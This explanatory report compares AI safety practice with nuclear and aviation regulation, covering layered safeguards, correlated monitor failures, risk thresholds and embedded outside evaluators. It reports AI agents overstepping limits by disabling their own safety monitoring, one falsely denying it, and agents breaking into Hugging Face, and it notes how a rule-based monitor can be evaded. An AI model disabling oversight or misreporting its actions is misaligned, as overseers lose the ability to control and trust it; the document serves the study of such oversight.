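Yang compared such pairs by calculating how many fully independent layers would give the same joint result. Any two judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.6 layers, while the rules plus one judge were equivalent to about 1.8 to 2.1. The judges' errors were correlated even when the models came from different companies, so changing suppliers does not by itself make a second judge independent. Some of the overlap may reflect actions that are hard for any checker to recognize, a share Yang estimates at 32 to 62 percent, depending on the method.

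Yang also found that a layer's own score is a poor guide to what it adds to the whole stack. Extra rules for cloud computing reduced the rule layer's misses by 20 percent, but the judges were already catching those cases, so the stack caught nothing new. Some checks referred difficult cases to a human reviewer, and five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether these referrals counted as catches. A company that counts them needs a reviewer available to handle them.

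The fixed rules may not perform as well against an attacker as they did in Yang's study, where nobody was adapting to the checks. A person who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9 percent on one set of unfamiliar cases.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did include an attacker. They also give the general formula for two layers that face the same input. If the layers miss a share p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is

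p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the rate expected under independence. For Yang's two judges, that rate is 1.1 percent, and a correlation of about 0.43 accounts for the other 4.1 percentage points.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two small, older language models by having automated attackers try to obtain answers to 100 harmful requests. On their main test model, one type of attack succeeded about 74 percent of the time without safeguards. The best safeguard, a separate model that classified requests and answers, cut this to 3 percent. A second type of attack got through that safeguard 19 percent of the time, with a thirtieth of the effort. A safeguard's strength therefore depends on the attack, and a single test can overstate it.

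The other six safeguards were much weaker. Based on separate tests of each one, a developer would have predicted that 47 percent of attacks would get past all six, but 57 percent did when the researchers attacked the assembled stack. The best of the six let through 65 percent on its own, so adding the other five helped, but less than half as much as predicted. The full stack of seven also refused 83 percent of harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, compared with 8 percent for the model alone.

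Commercial safeguards are probably much better than these, and the models used with them are certainly stronger. The researchers also could not show that particular pairs of safeguards shared a weakness. Two runs of the attack against the unprotected model agreed about as much as runs against any two safeguards did, largely because some harmful requests easily got answers whatever the defense. The more useful lesson for developers is to attack the assembled stack, since testing the parts separately overestimated its protection whenever the experiment could detect a difference.

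Similar overlaps may exist within the model's training. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI systems with seven conditions that could make them fail. Three of the techniques require few extra resources and fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI system's ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. These three shared almost all their failure conditions. For example, each could fail if a model learned early to fake good behavior, or if judging an answer were nearly as hard as producing it.

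Dung and Mai found less overlap between two other methods. One has AI systems debate each other before a human judge, and the other adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. If developers can combine them, the two methods would cover almost all the conditions. The researchers call their comparison exploratory, and it rests on their own reasoning about conditions they chose themselves. It still gives a reason to fund a technique that fails in unusual ways, even if that technique fails more often than the standard ones.

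### Where the comparison with reactors fails

The barriers in a reactor are made of different materials and do different physical jobs, so a flaw in the fuel cladding is no reason to expect a crack in the containment building. AI developers, by contrast, often use language models both to do the work and to check it, as Anthropic did when it reviewed its contractors' conversations. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends layers with partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component cannot defeat them all. The fixed rules in Yang's study fit this advice because they did not depend on a language model's judgment.

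Reactor safety systems also face mostly unintended faults, such as corroding pipes, although plants do have guards against saboteurs. People who attack AI models, by contrast, look for exactly the inputs on which all the layers fail. Testers and attackers have repeatedly got past the safeguards of leading models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, their success rate had been falling but was still relatively high.

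Reactor operators also usually have more time to respond. The IAEA group notes that most severe accidents develop slowly enough for staff to work out what is wrong and restore equipment. An AI agent can delete a file in a moment. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers who use its models, warns that the monitor runs separately from the agent's work, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. Stopping the agent at that point does not undo the action.

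The most important difference may be that an AI model can sometimes change its own safeguards. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine programming work. In the first, on October 3, an agent repairing a system turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Someone had earlier told the agent not to send messages while it searched Slack, a workplace chat application, and it treated that instruction as a reason to suppress the alerts.

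OpenAI discovered the second case on October 6. While moving a program to a new setup, an agent removed the program's connection to the monitor so that the code would match an example it was copying. It then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor. In both cases, the agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and taken ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol in the first case and GPT-6 Astra in the second, and adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

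OpenAI did not rate the incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The company suggested the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence (the agents were too determined to finish the job) but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. It is developing tests for whether models tend to evade monitoring and is making the monitoring harder to disable.

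The explanation matters for predicting what the agents will do next, but the monitoring was weaker either way. Developers rely on a monitor most when training has failed to make a model behave well. If that failure also leads the model to switch off the monitor, the two layers fail together, and multiplying their failure rates understates the chance that both fail. The false denial made things worse because it undermined another possible check, asking the agent what it had done.

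Reactor safeguards can also be disabled by the people operating them. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators had disconnected the emergency core cooling system for a test before the reactor exploded. The danger there came from the people running the plant, but with AI agents, the system under supervision may also be the one that edits the code. One remedy is to keep the monitor's settings where the agent has no permission to change them. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends this independence of authority.

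### The case for imperfect layers

Defenders of layered safeguards can accept most of this. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer but does not remove it, as long as the second layer catches something the first misses. Yang's second judge performed far worse than predicted but still halved the misses, from 10.5 to 5.2 percent. Dung and Mai worry a great deal about shared failures, but they still prefer using several layers to searching for one perfect technique, because no known technique is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe on its own. The critics' evidence supports choosing layers more carefully and making more modest claims about them.

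Layers can also reveal a problem early enough to fix it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. While monitoring limited internal use of the model, the company noticed unwanted behavior that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access and rebuilt the safeguards "around defense in depth". The new safeguards included a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of one at a time, and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.

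OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the improvements using its own incidents, so catching bad actions in replays of some of them is weaker evidence that the safeguards would catch new kinds of failure. The October cases came less than three months later.

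The extra time a layer provides is useful only if someone notices the problem and stops the work. OpenAI did this with its long-running model, and the IAEA group expects much the same from the operators of a plant that has lost one of its protections.

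## Nuclear power plants: risk targets, licenses and inspectors

An American nuclear plant's license limits how long the operator can keep the reactor running after a safety system fails. If a backup diesel generator breaks down, for example, the operator typically has between three days and two weeks to repair it before having to shut the reactor down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that issues the license, keeps its own inspectors at the plant to check that the operator complies.

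### Bombs and power plants

Most comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are about weapons and treaties, which have little to do with how a company should run a dangerous plant. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The IAEA's inspectors check that countries are not diverting uranium or plutonium into bombs, but the agency does not license power plants and cannot close them.

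*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover four areas: domestic safety regulation, the early years of the technology, strategy between rival states, and international agreements. A typical lesson comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and some researchers infer that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

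Critics of these comparisons object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good defense of studying nuclear history, but a weaker defense of a company's borrowing a nuclear term, since most readers will assume that the term fits.

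*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), an article in the security magazine War on the Rocks, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Gibbons accepts one similarity: an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But the harm from a model comes later, through the people who use it, and no government releases nuclear weapons for the public to use and improve.

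A nuclear power plant is a closer match for a frontier developer. A company runs it to make money, customers want what it produces, and both the company and its neighbors want to avoid an accident. But in the United States, the plant's owner does not decide how much risk the neighbors should accept.

### A license before the fuel goes in

Traditionally, a company needs a permit to build a reactor and a separate license to run it. Since 1989 it has also been able to apply for a combined license that covers both. The company submits a safety analysis that describes the site, the design and the accidents the plant should survive. NRC staff question the company about the analysis, an advisory committee of outside experts reviews it, and people who live nearby can ask for a hearing. Before the company loads fuel under a combined license, the NRC must find that the company has met the license's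 construction and testing criteria. A first operating license lasts up to 40 years.

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split the agency after years of criticism that the two jobs conflicted. AI developers also do both jobs when they use their own frameworks to decide whether a product they want to sell is safe enough.

### Counting the ways a core can melt

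Early regulators chose a set of serious accidents, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe, and required each plant to survive them even if an important component failed at the same time. This produced sturdy plants, but the method made little use of probabilities and provided no estimate of how likely a meltdown was.

Analysts try to answer that question with probabilistic risk assessment. They start with an event that disrupts the plant, such as losing power from the grid, and list the systems that must then work. Each system can succeed or fail, so the possibilities branch like a tree, and some branches end with a damaged core. For each system, the analysts also work backward from its failure to the stuck valves, broken pumps and human mistakes that could cause it.

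Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses grid power once in 50 years. In one of every 1,000 such losses, all its backup generators also fail, and in one of every ten of those cases, the staff don't restore power before the fuel overheats. This sequence damages the core 0.02 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000002 times per year, or once in 500,000 years. Adding up all the sequences gives the plant's core damage frequency. The generator failure rate has to include common-cause failures, such as the flood at Fukushima, or the total will be much too low.

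The first large study of this kind, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT for the American government, appeared in 1975. It estimated roughly one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A review panel found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had judged small leaks and operator errors a greater danger than the huge pipe breaks that regulators worried about most. The study was better at finding a plant's weak points than at reliably calculating its total risk, and engineers still use risk assessments heavily to find weak points.

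### How safe is safe enough

The NRC adopted two safety goals in 1986, after consulting the public. Under the first, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of sudden accidental death that people near a plant already face. Under the second, running the plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of dying of cancer. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal allows an added risk of about 1 in 2 million per year.

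A cooling pump is hard to judge against a figure like that, so the NRC's staff use a simpler benchmark of one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years. Core damage does not necessarily harm people nearby, because the containment building can hold most of the radioactive material, as it did at Three Mile Island. The NRC uses the goals and the benchmark to decide which new rules are worth their cost and which plant changes to allow, but neither is a legal limit.

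The United States has about 95 power reactors. If each one were exactly at the benchmark of one core-damage event per 10,000 years, the country could expect 95 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0095 events per year, or about one every 105 years. The chance of at least one in 40 years would be 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 32 percent. Most plants' own estimates are lower than the benchmark.

The operating record is too short to show whether those estimates are right. American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt at a large plant. A fleet at the benchmark would average 0.5 melts over that time. A fleet five times as dangerous would average 2.5, but would still have one or none about 29 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident from experience alone that the benchmark is met, engineers would need about 30,000 reactor-years without a melt, which would take the present fleet more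 than 300 years.

### Why AI companies have no such number

Most frontier developers' frameworks set no numerical limit on risk. They rely on capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds, which state how likely a given harm is allowed to be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compared the two and found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the harm they would accept. British nuclear regulators, by contrast, consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

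Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. Someone first decides how much risk is too much, and analysts then work out how a model could contribute to the harm and at what level of capability the risk would exceed that limit. American nuclear regulators already use risk figures indirectly too, to decide what safety measures a plant needs.

An example with invented numbers shows the appeal and the difficulty of a risk target. Suppose the limit is one additional successful biological attack per 10,000 years, and 20 groups each attempt one attack a year. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.0001 ÷ 20, or 5 in a million. If safeguards block 99 percent of the model's help, developers could accept a model that would raise that chance by 5 in 10,000 without safeguards. If 200 groups are trying, both limits are ten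 times lower. Nobody knows how many groups there are or can reliably convert a score on a biology test into a group's chance of success.

For this reason, Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. They also worry that a strict limit would give a company an incentive to produce low risk estimates. They still argue for setting a limit because it makes motivated reasoning harder. A company that has written down how much risk it will accept can less easily justify accepting more shortly before a launch.

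Nuclear engineers can't estimate the risk of a meltdown by counting past ones either, because there have been too few, but they do have records of how often thousands of pumps, valves and generators fail. These parts change slowly, and engineers can use records from one plant to help estimate failure rates at another. A developer may replace an AI model within months, and the new one may fail in different ways. Attackers also change their methods. Reactor analysts can concentrate on one bad outcome, a damaged core, while a general-purpose AI model could cause harm in ways that nobody has identified.

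Developers could still collect some of the missing data, such as how often monitors miss a forbidden action, how often agents get around a restriction, and how long staff take to notice. These figures would go out of date quickly and would be little help in predicting attacks that nobody has tried, but they would give risk estimates some basis in evidence.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, judge the missing limits more harshly. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that early nuclear risk analyses established levels of risk that society accepted, and that engineers still use such levels to judge weapons and other safety-critical systems. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of keeping the word "safety" but replacing the established methods and terms with vaguer ones, and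 call this "safety revisionism". In their view, the industry justifies looser limits by citing an arms race and speculative threats to human existence, and so takes a life-and-death decision away from democratic institutions.

Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military uses, where their criticism is strongest. If an air-defense system has to meet a reliability target, there is no good reason to exempt it because one component is now a language model. A general chatbot had no earlier target to abandon, and a developer that announced a risk of 1 in 10,000 today would largely be making up the number. Their complaint about who sets the limit does not depend on better data, though, because a legislature can decide how much risk the public should bear before anyone can measure that risk well. Koessler and colleagues, who are much friendlier to the companies' frameworks, also consider regulators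 the most legitimate actors to set the limit.

### Self-policing after Three Mile Island

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators at first cut back the emergency cooling, as the crew at Three Mile Island would do 18 months later. The reactor was at low power and they recovered in time, but nobody made sure that the operators of similar plants learned from the incident.

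The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, it sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities, and the team spends around two weeks watching people work. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It also accredits training programs and circulates reports of mishaps so that other plants can prepare for similar ones.

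INPO keeps the grades private but shares them with the chief executives of the other utilities at a closed annual meeting. A company with a poor plant has to explain itself to people who understand what the grade means. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after the industry's belief that another meltdown anywhere would ruin every company in it. The industry's mutual insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

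Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but little changed. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the owner's board that management was to blame, and the two top executives soon left. Both reactors stayed off for about two years. INPO's criticism carried far more weight once the government had closed the plant.

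American reactors became more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, though the NRC tightened its rules over the same period and owners had strong financial reasons to keep their plants running. The public cannot judge INPO's contribution from its inspection reports, which are confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold the INPO reports it received voluntarily. INPO's defenders think this secrecy helps staff speak more freely.

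### What AI industry bodies have

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. It publishes guidance on safety practices and helps members share information about threats, but its founders did not set it up to inspect and grade members. Insurers therefore have no industry grade to use in setting premiums.

Peer inspection would also be harder to arrange in AI. In 1979, most American utilities were regional monopolies, so a utility in Georgia could not use what its engineers learned at a plant in Pennsylvania to take that plant's customers. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers and staff, and an engineer from either company would learn valuable secrets by inspecting the other.

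AI developers do share some of the utilities' fear of a common disaster. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, American politicians began discussing urgent regulation of the whole industry. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

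The utilities policed themselves too, but under the NRC's authority. Some legal backing for outside checks on AI is beginning to appear. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and that the European Union's code of practice calls for independent evaluators. An auditor who can only inspect still has much less power than the NRC, which can close a plant.

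### Inspectors inside the company

The NRC normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. They work there every day, and the agency reassigns them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Federal regulations require the plant to give them office space and the same immediate access as a regular employee. Employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming.

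AI companies began trying something similar in March 2026. One person from METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, and the agents were often unreliable.

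These visits were the first embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside an AI company with access to its systems and staff. On September 12, 2026, Amodei promised to make the arrangement permanent at Anthropic. The evaluators would have the same access as the company's risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

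Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a METR team had started work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six people. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they assess.

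OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research. The terms of the agreements vary, and Transluce published its own in unusual detail.

| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as a regular employee's, by federal regulation | "Employee-like", by agreement | Six weeks with selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
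| Publication | The NRC publishes most inspection reports | METR publishes; Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November reports | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Power to stop work | The NRC can order a shutdown | None announced | None in the published terms; disputes can go to a board committee |

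Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will not see the results for internal models. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It can also publish a list of its requests for access and OpenAI's answers, so readers can see where its access was limited.

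Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. An NRC inspector can follow up a plant worker's concern without first getting such confirmation.

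Several researchers told NPR that this was much less than Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

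In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought OpenAI had picked good partners but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. Goodfire's role looked to him a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger commitment.

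Anthropic's arrangement has already had a serious test over publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report under older terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review under those terms, but it redacted nothing. Under the newer terms, METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose any redactions that mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

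METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but still publicly questioned Anthropic's finding that they had not reached the AI-research threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though the timing does not prove that the review caused the announcement. Either way, the review gave readers an informed second opinion in more depth than any earlier Risk Report had.

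Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's September principles for assessors also included time for the company to fix problems before publication. This is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could use, but it would be less reasonable for a finding that a model already in use is dangerous, because the public might need to know at once.

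Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter, with redactions allowed only for narrowly defined sensitive information. Serious unresolved problems should go to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body if the company's own governance fails. At present, an evaluator who finds something alarming can appeal to the company's leaders or try to publish. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant also cannot close a reactor alone, but works for an agency that can.

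Agencies do not always use that power. In late 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor lids of several plants and drafted an order to shut down one of them, Davis-Besse, for inspection. The NRC instead let it run until February 2002. Workers soon found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure cooling water. Resident inspectors had been on site throughout, and INPO had been visiting for two decades. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

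### Should AI copy nuclear regulation?

In October 2026 a former OpenAI safety lead called for AI to be regulated like nuclear power. In November Amodei called for less, but he listed embedded evaluators among five elements that American AI legislation should contain. If Congress adopted that element, developers could no longer withdraw the evaluators' access at will.

The main argument against copying nuclear licensing in full is that it is slow. The company behind two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for its combined license in March 2008 and received it almost four years later. The first of the two began commercial operation in July 2023. If an AI developer had to wait four years for permission to release a model, the model would be obsolete by then. Delay in building reactors has also harmed people, because utilities that did not build them often burned coal, which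 kills many people through air pollution. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, partly because of complaints like these.

A slow and expensive license would also favor the largest developers, who can most easily afford lawyers. The NRC reviews a machine that has one purpose, stays in one place, and will change little in design over 40 years. A regulator that reviewed an AI model as thoroughly would have to consider everything customers might do with it.

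The lack of reliable risk figures is a weaker objection. American regulators licensed power reactors for nearly two decades before Rasmussen's study, and for almost three before the NRC had numerical safety goals. They relied on conservative engineering rules and on their right to refuse a license. Three Mile Island showed that they also made mistakes that better risk analysis might have caught.

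Congress could also adopt parts of the nuclear system without requiring advance approval of every model, which would be the slowest part. It could give public inspectors permanent access to frontier developers and let an agency halt a training run or a release when inspectors find a serious problem. The agency would need people who understand frontier models well enough to know when to intervene, and it would have to compete with the companies it inspects to hire them.

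## Aviation: certification, delegated checks and accident investigation

In September 2023, Anthropic admitted in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that its AI Safety Levels involved "building the airplane while flying it". It used the phrase to explain why it would have to start following parts of the policy before it could define the levels above ASL-3.

People often describe rushed projects as "building the plane while flying it." Aviation law lets a manufacturer send up test pilots in an unapproved aircraft, but not paying passengers. By contrast, Anthropic was already selling access to Claude 2, though it thought the model was too weak to pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

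AI developers have compared their work to aviation for different purposes. Anthropic compared its policy to the tests that aircraft manufacturers run before selling a plane, which made testing before release look like normal business practice. OpenAI cites aerospace as one source of its layered safeguards, and says its safety cases will struggle to meet aviation's standard.

By June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for an AI regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American agency that approves aircraft designs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called cars, airplanes and drugs the best analogy for AI at its current stage, because all three are essential to the economy and can kill many people if badly designed or operated.

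Under this proposal, an outside tester would examine every model above a certain computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. The testers could belong to a public agency or to private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Companies would have to report safety incidents promptly, but Amodei's list does not include anyone to investigate them. He added that the most powerful systems might soon be less like airplanes and more like nuclear material for weapons, and would then need stricter rules.

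David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called such an agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driver's licenses. Fortune (2026) reported his view that models would wait in long queues for approval while China imposed no such constraints. Aircraft certification is slow. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in January 2012 and received it in March 2017, even though the plane was only an update of a 1960s design.

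### How the FAA approves a design

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. The manufacturer needs another approval to build aircraft to that design, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate before it can carry passengers. For an airliner, the manufacturer's engineers list what each system does, work out how it could fail and rate each failure by its effect.

| Failure class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level |
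|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to cope reliably | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work or some inconvenience | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

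The one-in-a-billion figure comes from old accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They then assumed, rather arbitrarily, that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and limited each to one per billion hours. The FAA also forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure.

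Engineers follow DO-178C, a standard from the nonprofit RTCA, instead of giving software a failure rate, because software does not wear out. The FAA accepts the standard as a way to meet its rules. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A software and 26 for level D. At level A, engineers trace the code to written requirements and test every decision to show that each condition in it can change the outcome by itself. Someone other than the author has to check 30 of the 71 objectives.

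### Why testing cannot prove one in a billion

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than one in a billion per hour, engineers would have to test the system for so long that one with exactly that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of running that long without failing. Solving e^(−T/1,000,000,000) = 0.05 gives about 3 billion hours.

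A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to accumulate the required flight hours. One failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that no feasible amount of testing could establish the very high reliability required of flight-critical software. Running several separately written versions does not solve the problem, because engineers would also have to prove that the versions fail independently. The FAA therefore relies mainly on evidence about the design: backups that do not share a weakness, failure records for individual parts, and documents showing how engineers wrote and checked the software. Flight tests confirm parts of this analysis.

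AI developers can run far more tests than aircraft makers can. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A developer might therefore manage three billion trials, if it could reliably recognize every failure among them. But the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system stays the same, and neither assumption is safe for a model that faces attackers and frequent updates.

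Evidence about the design is much harder to get for AI than for aircraft. Engineers can trace flight software to its requirements, but nobody wrote the billions of numbers in an AI model one by one, and researchers can explain only part of what those numbers do. AI developers therefore have to rely more on testing than aircraft makers do, although testing is poor evidence about rare disasters.

### A fixed aircraft and a changing model

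A type certificate covers one design within stated limits, such as those on weight, speed and altitude. The manufacturer needs approval to change the design. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable limits. One customer asks it for a poem, another gives it access to hospital records, and a third connects it to software that the developer has never seen. Because the effect of a failure depends on what each customer does with the model's output, engineers cannot rate the failure by its effect.

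Developers also sometimes replace a model within weeks, and they can change the filters or the instructions around it even faster.

The FAA has begun to face this problem because manufacturers want to put machine learning into aircraft. Its 2024 roadmap for AI separates systems that stop learning before approval from systems that keep learning in service, and it favors starting with low-risk uses. A regulator of frontier models could similarly approve one fixed version of a model for one purpose, such as helping to run a power grid. Amodei's proposal would instead test general-purpose models for only four dangers. This would make the job manageable, but the approval would not cover a model's other risks.

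### Delegated checks and the 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the work on its behalf. Boeing has a unit of employees, paid by Boeing, who are authorized to review the company's designs and approve them for the FAA. At the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45. In 2019 the agency's acting head told Congress that the FAA would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all of this work itself.

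There were arguments for delegation besides cost. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than any visiting official could, and American passenger airlines had gone from 2009 to 2018 without a fatal accident.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted farther forward, which made the nose rise too easily in some steep maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them at a time.

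Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. If Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic, it could not have let MCAS depend on a single sensor.

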